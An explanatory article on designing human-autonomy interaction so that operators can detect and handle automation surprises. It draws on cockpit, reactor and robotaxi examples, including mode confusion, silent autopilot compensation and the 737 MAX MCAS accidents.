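# Designing human-autonomy interaction for unpredictable systems: how interfaces and decision support help operators cope with the unexpected

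## Operators, autonomous systems and disturbances: the basic ideas

Human-autonomy interaction is the study and design of how people work with machines that act on their own. It grew out of research on aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and now also covers driverless cars, hospital software and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. One of its oldest problems is how to handle situations that the designers did not foresee, or machine behavior that the supervisor did not expect. The supervisor then has to work out what is wrong and respond, often within minutes, using only the available screens and controls.

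An autonomous system, broadly defined, is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions toward a goal for some time without a person directing each one. Examples include autopilots, controllers that hold a chemical reactor at a set temperature, robotaxis, and software agents that book travel. The operator is the person responsible for supervising such a system, advising it, or intervening in its operation, on site or remotely. Supervising means watching the system, with the power to step in. Advising means giving it a fact or a judgement while it keeps control, as when a remote worker tells a waiting robotaxi which lane is open. Intervening means changing the system's goals, stopping it, or taking the controls.

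*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways of dividing the work between people and autonomous systems in power grids, water supply and other critical infrastructure. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without routine human involvement, for example when it balances electrical load within milliseconds. With the human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human in the loop, it cannot take a high-impact action until a person approves. With the human in command, people set the goals and limits, and the system works within them. One installation may switch between these arrangements or use several at once. The difference between "on" and "in" the loop matters most in practice because, if the person is distracted, a bad action goes ahead in the first case and waits for approval in the second.

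### Disturbances and unexpected behaviour

A disturbance is an event that pushes the system or its surroundings away from the plan, such as a flooded road, a blocked pipe or a sudden change of wind. Sharma and Pursiainen divide the vulnerabilities of robots by origin into external, internal and mixed. External vulnerabilities come from changing surroundings or hostile interference, and internal ones from failing sensors, worn hardware or software defects. In mixed cases, external pressure exposes an internal weakness.

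Unexpected behaviour by the system is a separate matter because it depends on what the operator expected. A robotaxi that brakes hard on an empty road may have a faulty sensor, or it may be following a rule the operator never learned. Either way, the operator faces an automation surprise, which is an action or failure to act that the operator did not expect.

The distinction affects where an operator should look for evidence. If a flood has closed the road, the vehicle's own cameras and position data are probably the best evidence. If the vehicle itself is behaving oddly, the fault may have corrupted those data, and the operator needs a source that does not depend on them. The two cases can look identical for the first minute or so.

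### Robust, brittle, resilient

Engineers usually respond to disturbances by building a system that tolerates more of them, which is robustness, though people often call it resilience. Woods (2015) found that people use "resilience" for four different ideas: rebound after a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch when surprise challenges a system's limits, and the capacity to keep adapting over the long run. In *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, Eisenberg distinguishes the middle two. A robust system continues to function as intended, while an extensible one stretches its function to support new needs.

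For unforeseen events, the important sense of resilience is the ability to stretch. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past its boundaries, and treats resilience as the opposite.

If a café can serve 60 customers an hour, a second espresso machine that raises this to 90 makes it more robust. The machine does not change what happens when demand exceeds the new limit, such as when two coaches arrive with 120 people. In a brittle café, orders get mixed up, the queue stops moving, and even the regulars leave without coffee. In a resilient café, service gets worse but continues, because the owner cuts the menu to coffee and pastries, moves the person washing dishes to the till, and sends someone down the queue to take orders.

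Woods argues that every system has such a limit because resources are finite and conditions change. Systems also tend to be more brittle than the people in charge believe, because staff compensate for gaps without managers noticing. Managers who see only the smooth result may then cut the slack that made it possible. Woods lists three patterns of collapse. Problems can cascade faster than the system responds, until it reaches saturation and has no capacity left. Groups can pursue their own goals at each other's expense. An organisation can also keep using an approach after evidence shows that it no longer works. These claims rest on case studies, including some from hospitals and military history, which are better for showing how collapse happens than for estimating how often.

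### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, is the best-known account of why the operator's part is so hard. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases. Automating the easy work also makes the difficult work harder, because the easy work kept the operator in practice.

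Automation leaves operators two jobs, monitoring and taking over, and both are hard for people. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the company installed it because it decides faster and more accurately than a person. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

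Taking over fails for other reasons. Manual skill and the ability to recall how the plant works both fade without use. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing, but someone who must take over at once has no time for this. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the task requires more skill than routine work. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the largest investment in operator training.

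Bainbridge mainly offers an argument, with some studies as evidence, and a few of those studies show benefits from automation. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots handling aircraft emergencies planned in more depth under autopilot, apparently because it freed them to think. Automation can therefore help even in an emergency. Problems arise when its design assumes that operators are ready and informed but does nothing to make them so.

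Christoffersen and Woods (2002) go further in *How to make automated systems team players*, arguing that many automated systems perform adequately only because people are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative machines. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to the safety profession. It argues that the profession treats human variability as a liability in its training, procedures and automation, yet few of these would work without it.

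### The operator's five steps

An operator who meets trouble of either kind has five things to do:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Understand what is happening and where it is heading.
3. Choose what to do, including whether to leave the system alone.
4. Act on that choice.
5. Check that the action worked, and go round again if it did not.

The first four come from human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. In 2022 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a human reliability method called IDHEAS-ECA. It models a task through detection, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and adds coordination between teams as a fifth function. An earlier NRC review of research in psychology and human factors found much the same set. A task may need only some of these functions, but it fails if any of the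 ones it needs fails, as when an operator diagnoses a problem correctly and then presses the wrong button.

The NRC method treats checking the result as the last part of action execution, but for an autonomous system it should be a separate step. A hand valve either turns or sticks, whereas a vehicle told to pull over runs the instruction through its own planning software and may keep driving if the software finds no legal place to stop.

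### The time budget

All of this has to happen before the harm does. Counting from the start of the disturbance:

time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act + time for the action to take effect ≤ time until harm

The NRC does this calculation slightly differently. It defines the time available as the whole window, from the start of the event until action no longer helps, minus the delay before operators receive and acknowledge the first cue. The time required is thinking time plus execution time. The time an action needs to take effect is included only implicitly, in when the window closes. Giving it a separate term makes it visible to designers, who can sometimes shorten it. Checking time is not counted, because a successful action prevents the harm whether or not anyone confirms it, but any second attempt must fit in the time left over.

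In a hypothetical reactor, a partial blockage starts to cut the flow of cooling water at minute 0, and the contents will overheat at minute 20 unless cooling is restored. The automatic controller opens the cooling valve wider to compensate, so the temperature holds steady for 8 minutes before it climbs and sets off an alarm. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. The operator gets to the alarm a minute later, so noticing the problem has taken 9 minutes. Finding the cause takes another 6 minutes, choosing the backup cooling circuit takes 2, and starting it takes 1. The circuit then needs 4 minutes to bring the temperature down, so the whole response takes 22 minutes, 2 more than are available.

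| Design change | Stage it shortens | Minutes saved | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm on the valve's position as well as on temperature | Notice, from 9 to 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Display of expected against actual cooling flow | Understand, from 6 to 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Backup circuit already chilled | Take effect, from 4 to 2.5 | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| Ready-made comparison of the options | Choose, from 2 to 1 | 1 | 21 |
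| One button to start the backup | Act, from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 21.5 |

The earlier alarm saves the most time, and only the first two changes are each enough to rescue the reactor. The ranking would be different for a different plant, but no change can ever save more time than its stage took. Here, even an instantaneous start button would have saved only one minute, and the operator needed two.

Bainbridge suggests that operators can also "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. If this operator cut the reactor's feed by reflex on hearing the alarm, and that delayed overheating until minute 25, the original 22 minutes would fit within the deadline. This does not work for failures that unfold within a few seconds. For those, Bainbridge concludes that the response must be automated and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are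 unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

Averages flatter a design, because some crews are slower than others. The NRC method therefore treats both time required and time available as probability distributions, and calculates the chance P<sub>t</sub> that the first exceeds the second. It combines this with P<sub>c</sub>, the chance of a mistake even with enough time:

P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

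Suppose the reactor totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the deadline stays at 20 minutes, and P<sub>c</sub> is 5%. With the original design, crews run out of time about 75% of the time. The earlier alarm cuts that to 9%, and adding the display, which brings the average total to 13 minutes, cuts it to 1%. The overall chance of failure falls from 76% with the original design to 14% with the alarm and 6% with both changes. At that point nearly all the remaining risk comes from error, so making the crew even faster would help very little.

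The weak point of such numbers is their source. For manual actions during fires, NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as possible. This works for fires that someone has anticipated, but nobody can rehearse an unforeseen event, so the margin in the time budget has to cover it.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Three properties of the system largely determine how long the steps take. Observability is how well an operator can see what the system is doing and how its task is going. Predictability is how well an operator can tell what the system will do next. Directability is how easily an operator can change the system's goals, priorities or actions while it works. Christoffersen and Woods named observability and directability as the two characteristics to design in from the beginning, and counted predictability as part of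 observability.

The fullest account of observability, predictability and directability is the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for government. The guide extends observability to the information sources and calculations behind a recommendation. In the guide, predictability covers both the machine's intentions and a projection of where the situation will end up on its present course. Directability includes the power to stop a process, change its course, switch between levels of autonomy, or override the machine and control it by hand. A National Academies report describes predictability as mutual, a property that both people and machines need when they work together.

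A robotaxi waiting behind a double-parked van can illustrate observability, predictability and directability. The car is observable if the remote operator's screen shows that the software has classed the van as queuing traffic. It is predictable if the screen also shows that the car will wait two more minutes and then try to pass. It is directable if the operator can mark the van as parked and the car then plans a new route around it. A car can easily have some of these properties without the others; for example, it may have an excellent display but no control except a stop button.

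The MITRE guide has ten themes. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) explain in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* that the team screened 76 papers, summarised 39 and sorted the advice by subject. Several of the other themes fit the five steps closely. Directing attention supports noticing, common ground (shared and current beliefs about the situation) supports understanding, and "exploring the solution space" (generating and comparing distinct courses of action) supports choosing. The remaining themes are adaptability, calibrated trust (knowing when to rely on the machine), information presentation and the design process. Because the guide condenses a literature, a requirement's inclusion shows that researchers recommend it, but experiments are needed to establish how much difference it makes.

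The recommendations can also conflict. McDermott and colleagues ask that a system degrade gracefully, so that operators have time to recover. Bainbridge had argued the opposite, that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to spot. Both are right in terms of the time budget, because a slow decline delays the harm, but operators notice it later if nothing signals it. The reactor's controller caused both delays when it opened the valve wider. An alarm on the valve's position would have kept the extra minutes while alerting operators to the problem.

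## Why autonomous systems surprise their operators

A person supervising an autonomous system relies on three things staying consistent with one another: the world, the machine's model of the world, and the person's own model of the machine. The machine's model consists of its sensor readings, its settings and the assumptions its designers built in. The operator's model is a working idea of what the machine is doing and why. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) treats gaps between these three as potential mismatches, and each gap produces a different kind of surprise.

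Central heating can go wrong in all three ways. The controller's model of the world is wrong when afternoon sun falls on the thermostat. It reads 24 degrees while the bedrooms are at 15, so the controller, working correctly on a false reading, keeps the boiler off. The householder's model of the controller is wrong when the thermostat switches itself to an economy program at ten o'clock. If he turns up the dial at a quarter past, he gets no heat and can't see why. The householder's model of the world is wrong when someone leaves an upstairs window open. The boiler burns more gas to hold the rooms at 20 degrees, so he assumes all is well until a freezing night, when the boiler reaches full output and the temperature starts to drop.

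Each problem also needs a different fix. A second thermometer would expose the false reading but not the hidden economy program, which needs a visible label. To notice the open window, the operator needs a gauge showing how hard the boiler is working.

### Hidden mode changes

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input, as caps lock does on a keyboard. Mode confusion occurs when the machine is not in the mode the operator thinks it is in. It is a common problem in airliners, whose autopilots have many modes and sometimes switch between them without a direct command from the pilot.

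One such surprise occurred in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. A captain cleared to climb to 5,000 feet dialled in that altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot level off at the chosen height instead of climbing indefinitely. Soon after 4,000 feet the autopilot began to level off and, in doing so, disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel to climb faster. This cancelled the levelling off, and because capture was already disarmed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed another button to level off, at about 5,500 feet. In fact capture had armed, but the autopilot had since disarmed it, and the only sign of this was a small display window that had gone blank.

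Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, uses this case to show how a computer can find such traps at the design stage. The method needs two state diagrams, which set out the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. One diagram describes the autopilot. The other describes what a pilot might plausibly believe about it, going by training materials or natural expectation. Simplified a little, they look like this:

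| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot believes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if already armed | The same |
| Pilot selects a way of climbing | Climbs that way and leaves the capture setting alone | The same, so the altitude limit still applies |
| Aircraft nears the target altitude | If capture is armed, starts levelling off and disarms capture | Nothing changes |
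| Aircraft reaches the target altitude | Holds that altitude | The same, and capture has done its job |

The two diagrams differ in the third row, but that alone does not make a surprise. A good mental model leaves out detail that the operator doesn't need. What matters is whether the pilot's expectation still comes true, so Rushby states a condition that should always hold. Write E for "the pilot expects the aircraft to level off", C for "capture is armed" and M for the autopilot's current pitch mode, which governs how it climbs or levels off. Then:

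E is true exactly when C is true or M = levelling off

A program called Murφ then starts from the initial state, tries every event in every order, and records each new combination it reaches. With four pitch modes, capture armed or not, and a level-off expected or not, there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The search stops when it finds one that breaks the condition or when it has no new ones left to try. Here it took 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

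| Event | Pitch mode | Capture | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | **No** | **Yes** |

This is the captain's mistake, found without a captain or a simulator.

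Attempts to repair the design also produced surprises. Leveson and Palmer had examined the same autopilot by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby ran the search on that version and found that pressing the altitude hold button now cancelled capture, which the pilot would still expect to be armed. Undoing that part of the change exposed another problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during the level-off would expect to have cancelled it, but the aircraft would level off anyway. The search found no further surprises after a third change, which made the autopilot ignore the button during the manoeuvre. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might upset other desired behaviour, but they had not reported this particular problem in their manual review.

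Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random moments. The repaired design then failed in many ways. It passed again once the model included a light showing whether capture was armed and a pilot who checked the light before every action. That result assumes the pilot has time to look, because the model does not represent time. In the simulator, the mode changed a tenth of a second before the captain's adjustment, too late for a light to have warned the captain beforehand. A light could still have helped afterwards, since a climb of nearly 1,000 feet at that rate takes about 15 seconds.

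The approach has other limits, most of which Rushby acknowledges. The diagrams may not match the real MD-88, and they leave out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right mental model under load. More important for unforeseen events, the search compares the operator's beliefs with the machine's logic but assumes that almost everything in the outside world behaves as expected. It can't discover that a sensor might give false readings unless someone has included that possibility in the model. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later paired the exhaustive search with simulation to use the strengths of each.

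### Silent compensation until a limit is reached

In 1985, automatic control camouflaged a failure on a China Airlines 747, as Bainbridge had warned it could. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) recounts how the outer right engine slowly lost power, which would normally have swung the nose to the right. The autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged.

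In another case, which a captain reported to NASA in 1987, a crew member caught the problem in time. While feeding all three engines from tank 2, the second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from a cabin window and meanwhile saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, the tanks were about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly holding the wings level.

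The wheel had been turning in front of three people. Norman took part in an informal replay of the leak in a 727 simulator, and the second officer also missed the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. A cue can be present and still useless if it changes slowly and nothing draws attention to it.

As with the reactor's cooling valve, compensation gives the operator useful time only if the operator learns of the trouble while it lasts. If the machine doesn't report the trouble, giving it more power to compensate keeps the operator unaware for longer. A stronger autopilot could have held the 747 level for longer, but the crew would have been just as unprepared when it reached its limit, perhaps with an engine in worse condition.

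### Automated systems that hide or oppose each other

Most large systems contain many controllers, and a compensating controller can hide the misbehaviour of another one just as well as it hides a sick engine. The slides by Woods summarise a study of this by Rayo and colleagues (2025), *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, which reanalysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The team used a method called automation-centred process tracing. It follows an event from beginning to end and asks how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation developed, and how they ended. The study has six main findings:

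1. Automated systems can interfere with the crew's work and with one another. Some overruled or counteracted crews who were trying to fix a worsening situation.
2. Automatic safeguards can fail too. A missed fault can delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis, and a false alert can prompt the wrong action.
3. Connections between systems can spread a fault, including from systems that only provide information to systems that control the aircraft.
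4. As automation grows more complex, crews can find its misbehaviour harder to diagnose, because the cues are ambiguous or buried among other alerts.
5. Crews can struggle to keep the automation set up to suit events. It may be unclear who or what controls a given function, and control may pass to the crew late and abruptly.
6. Time constrains what crews can do. Misbehaviour can also speed up events, or strike in a busy phase of flight.

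The detailed findings show why combinations cause trouble. When one system compensates for another's misbehaviour, it can put the aircraft into an unusual state that is harder to recover from than the original problem. Complexity can also hide a dependency shared by components meant to back each other up, so that a single fault disables both.

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a faulty gauge causes one controller to drain a tank. A second controller adds gas to keep the tank's pressure constant. The operator sees steady pressure and a normal level reading, and both are misleading. Switching off the second controller would reveal the problem but would also let the pressure drop suddenly.

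The eighteen events show that these mechanisms occur in real operations, but not how common they are, because the sample is small and includes only events that investigators thought worth writing up. The findings all describe what automation "can" do. The same study found that crews played a central part in resolving the misbehaviour, usually by reconfiguring the automation. *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (Perez Gago and Hansman, 2026) reports similar findings from a review of airliner failures between 2000 and 2024: crews had become better at handling failures in relatively simple systems, but had more trouble when the cues were subtle or delayed, or when one system unexpectedly depended on another.

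### Wrong, strong and silent

An autonomous system is dangerous when it can act on a false picture of the world. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) traces this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about literal-minded machines in 1950. Such a machine takes actions that would be right if its model of the world were accurate, but it cannot detect when the model is wrong.

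Dekker and Woods's title describes automation that is wrong, strong and silent. Automation is wrong when its model does not match the actual situation. It is strong when designers or operators have given it a lot of authority, such as the power to take over the flight path. It is silent when people get little feedback about how it is configured, what it is doing and what comes next. Dekker and Woods add a fourth property, being hard to direct, which means that the crew cannot easily reconfigure, override or stop the automation. In the terms used earlier, silent automation lacks observability, and automation that is hard to direct lacks directability.

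Dekker and Woods's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down when the aircraft pitched up too far. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to force the aircraft's nose down even though its pitch was normal. MCAS could stop after 10 seconds, but it restarted 5 seconds later for as long as the false reading lasted. By Dekker and Woods's account, it had about twice the pilots' power over pitch. It also moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots could move it back with their electric switches.

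The Lion Air crew in the first accident did not know that MCAS existed, because the manuals and training did not describe it. An alert that the aircraft's angle sensors disagreed might have given them a clue, but it did not work on 80% of the 737 MAX fleet.

Before the second accident, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, Boeing had published a recovery procedure that relied on turning a hand wheel to move the stabilizer. The aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the wheel against the force of the air. Their remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

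Many people said afterwards that the automation had not failed, since the software did what its designers specified. That is true only if "the automation" means the software without its sensor, its alerts or the controls for overriding it. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that the concept of automation failure becomes inadequate as the boundaries of the system expand. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, offers a practical way around this problem by focusing on the interface. Automation can lead to a safety event while performing as designed, so the interface has to convey its state and behaviour whether or not the automation has failed.

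MCAS was probably bad engineering, and standard cross-checks between sensors would probably have prevented both crashes. But Dekker and Woods argue that similar events keep happening in other industries, including share trading and drug infusion, and that fixing each one separately leaves the general risk in place. They want risk analyses and test programmes to treat misbehaviour by strong, silent automation as a top-level failure mode. Two crashes of one aircraft type can't prove how general the pattern is, but a cross-check protects only against the bad input its designer anticipated, and the next bad input may come from a different source.

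### How often surprises occur

The best counts come from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The working group coded 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, along with 734 reports that pilots and others sent to NASA's confidential reporting system between 2001 and 2007.

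| Issue present | Accidents | Major incidents | Reports to NASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Understanding of the automation was inadequate | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were "out of the loop" and unprepared to take control | 54% | 50% | 12% |

Mode selection errors appeared in 27% of the accidents. None of these figures is a rate per flight. The group chose events relevant to managing the flight path and coded only what the original reports contained. Boards often investigate a major incident because something odd happened, which probably inflates the 60%. With 26 accidents, one case changes the share by about four percentage points.

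The second row suggests another bias. Surprising behaviour was common in the reports to NASA, but hardly any of them cited poor understanding, which accident investigators cited in a third of cases. People may be better at noticing that a machine surprised them than at recognising a gap in their own knowledge, although the events also differed.

Drawing on observers' notes from routine flights, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots who called out and cross-checked every mode change, as procedures required, still experienced mode confusion. The crews who avoided it had worked out in advance what a mode selection would lead to. This favours displays that show what the automation will do next over displays that only name its current mode.

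More recent evidence shows that the problems persist. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 pilot reports from the same NASA system, covering 2017 to 2024. The reported events included breaches of altitude limits, unstable approaches, terrain warnings and programming errors. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports do not show whether surprises are becoming more or less frequent.

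### Is the fault poor feedback or too much automation?

Norman attributes the problems blamed on "overautomation" to missing feedback and interaction. He compares a captain who hands the aircraft to the autopilot with one who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. Neither captain is flying any longer. But as an engine loses power, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and the captain would start looking for the cause. The autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. Norman concludes that automation is, if anything, "not powerful enough", because it cannot monitor its own behaviour and report on it sensibly.

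Norman supports this with a 1979 crash at Cape Cod in which automation played no part. The commuter aircraft came in too low, and the first officer did not realise that the captain, who seldom answered callouts anyway, was incapacitated. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Silence from a human pilot can therefore be as dangerous as silence from a machine. But the study is also evidence against relying on feedback alone, because the first officers had working instruments and were still reluctant to take control.

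The China Airlines dive and the fuel leak fit Norman's account well. Both problems grew slowly, and the crews were well able to handle them once they knew. The altitude-capture case fits less well because, although a better display could have shortened the overshoot, only a change in the mode logic could have prevented the captain's adjustment from cancelling the level-off.

In the 737 MAX accidents, MCAS's authority over the stabilizer was a large part of the problem. Better feedback might have saved the Lion Air flight, whose crew did not know what was moving the stabilizer. The Ethiopian crew had a published procedure and still could not overcome what MCAS had done. Earlier feedback might have led them to act before the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand, but after that, better displays could not have helped. They needed a weaker MCAS, one that acted only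 once, or a manual control that worked at high speed.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "powerful", which can refer to how much a machine can do or to how well it can judge whether it should. Norman wanted machines with better judgment. MCAS could do a great deal but had almost no such judgment, since it did not even compare two sensors. Besides feedback, Norman recommended continual interaction and design for the worst case, and a generous reading of his recommendations would include a usable override. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the problems as breakdowns in coordination between operators and automation, and rejects the choice between over-automation and human error.

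Giving automation high authority can also save lives. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group notes that when a US Airways jet lost both engines and came down on the Hudson River in 2009, an automatic limit on the wing's angle to the airflow helped the crew. Removing authority from all automation would give up this protection. A more useful design test is whether an operator who realizes the machine is wrong would still have the time and physical means to undo what it has done.

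## How people solve problems under time pressure and uncertainty

An operator can overrule a machine only after working out that it is wrong, and how long that takes depends largely on whether the problem is familiar. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run industrial plants, distinguished three kinds of skilled behaviour, guided by practised skill, stored rules, or knowledge of how the system works.

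### Routine, rules and reasoning

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious attention, as when a driver keeps a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a situation and applies a rule learned from experience, training or a manual, as when a driver eases off the accelerator because the tyres are slipping on ice. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. If the car pulls to the left, burns more fuel than usual and smells hot, a driver who has never met this combination has to work out a possible cause from how a car works, such as a sticking brake, and find a way to test it.

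Reasoning from knowledge is the slowest because the driver has to consciously choose a goal, imagine what each action would do, and discard the actions that would fail, one step at a time. With a familiar problem, the driver already knows from experience what to do. A truly novel event forces people to reason from knowledge because skills and rules both come from earlier encounters.

Operators can treat the same gauge reading as a cue for a rule or as evidence about the physical state of the plant, and they find it hard to switch from the first interpretation to the second. Rasmussen showed this with testimony about the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. One operator later told Congress that he had taken a high gauge reading to mean too much water in the system, which is what it meant in the emergency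 procedure. Another recalled that the crew was "still trying to determine which procedure to go by", although nobody had written one for what was happening.

Writing more procedures helps only up to a point. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for if-then checklists to cover. A machine with 20 components that can each work or fail has 20 possible single failures and 190 possible pairs of failures, but 2<sup>20</sup> combinations in all, or just over a million. Most of those will never occur, so checklists for single failures are still useful, but they don't help with the other combinations.

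In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen drew a design rule from the three kinds of behaviour. An interface should support all three without forcing people into more demanding thought than the task needs. For a known fault, it should give the operator the known remedy at once, without explaining the physics, but it should show enough of the physics for the operator to reason about a new fault.

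### How experts decide quickly

Experienced people often handle difficult situations fast without any visible reasoning. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. Instead, according to his recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognises the situation as a familiar type, which brings to mind a likely action, some cues to watch and what should happen next. The expert then imagines carrying out that action. If it seems to work, the expert does it. If it nearly works, the expert adjusts it, and otherwise moves on to the next action that comes to mind.

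A remote operator might see that a robotaxi has stopped behind a van with flashing hazard lights. The operator recognises a delivery stop and pictures the car pulling out to pass. A bus is coming the other way, so the operator pictures the car passing after the bus instead, and approves that plan. In perhaps five seconds, the operator has chosen a workable action without asking whether it is the best one.

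Now suppose the van has stopped because a fire hose lies across the road. The operator has matched the situation to the wrong pattern, and the mental check will not reveal the mistake because the operator imagines the road without the hose. Recognition is therefore weakest when a new problem looks like an old one. The check also requires the operator to picture what the machine will do next, so even an expert cannot use it with an unpredictable system.

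Evidence is mixed on whether experience protects against this. When 16 pilots faced unreliable airspeed readings in an A320 simulator, test pilots took 23 seconds on average to react and airline pilots took 43. In other research on unfamiliar flight situations, experience sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did slight harm. Experience may fail to help because long practice in normal conditions makes people's expectations rigid.

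The easiest way for designers to help operators avoid confusing similar situations is to show the features that distinguish them. In the robotaxi example, the interface would give the operator a view past the van before offering a "pass" button.

### Building and replacing an explanation

When people don't recognize a situation, they have to make sense of it. Klein and other researchers call a person's working explanation a frame. It connects separate observations and guides what the person looks for next. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, stress that sensemaking involves anticipating events as well as explaining them, because the explanation of what has happened shapes what people expect to happen.

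People can respond in three ways to an observation that does not fit their frame. When the gauge reading for the leaking fuel tank fell, the airliner crew could have decided that the gauge was wrong and kept their frame. They could have extended the frame, for instance by supposing that an open valve was letting fuel move between tanks. Or they could have replaced it with the correct one, that fuel was leaving the aircraft.

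Sensemaking can go wrong when people defend a bad frame by explaining away each contrary sign, or when they lose their frame and find no other. People without a frame cannot make sense of the readings as a whole, and they react to whichever one changed last.

Diagnosis can be slow even when it succeeds. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, 20 airline pilots flew a simulator in which the airspeed reading drifted below the true speed by one knot every second after lift-off. They could have caught the fault by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, its ground speed or the feel of the controls. The 18 pilots with a valid time took about two minutes on average to name the problem. When an engine lost power later in the same session, those who named it correctly needed about 20 seconds. Every pilot has a frame ready for a failed engine, but to recognize a false reading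 they first have to doubt an instrument. A display could speed up this diagnosis by showing the airspeed next to an estimate from independent sources, so that the pilot sees the disagreement without having to suspect it first.

### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are easy to confuse. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. People blink and flinch within about a tenth of a second, and the stress continues if the threat seems real. Surprise is a slower response to an event that does not fit the current frame. It can occur without startle, as with the drifting airspeed reading. Lightning in a thunderstorm may startle a pilot even though it is not much of a surprise.

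Surprise appears to be more common than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle among US aviation incident reports from 1994 to 2013, though the counts depend on how pilots described their own reactions.

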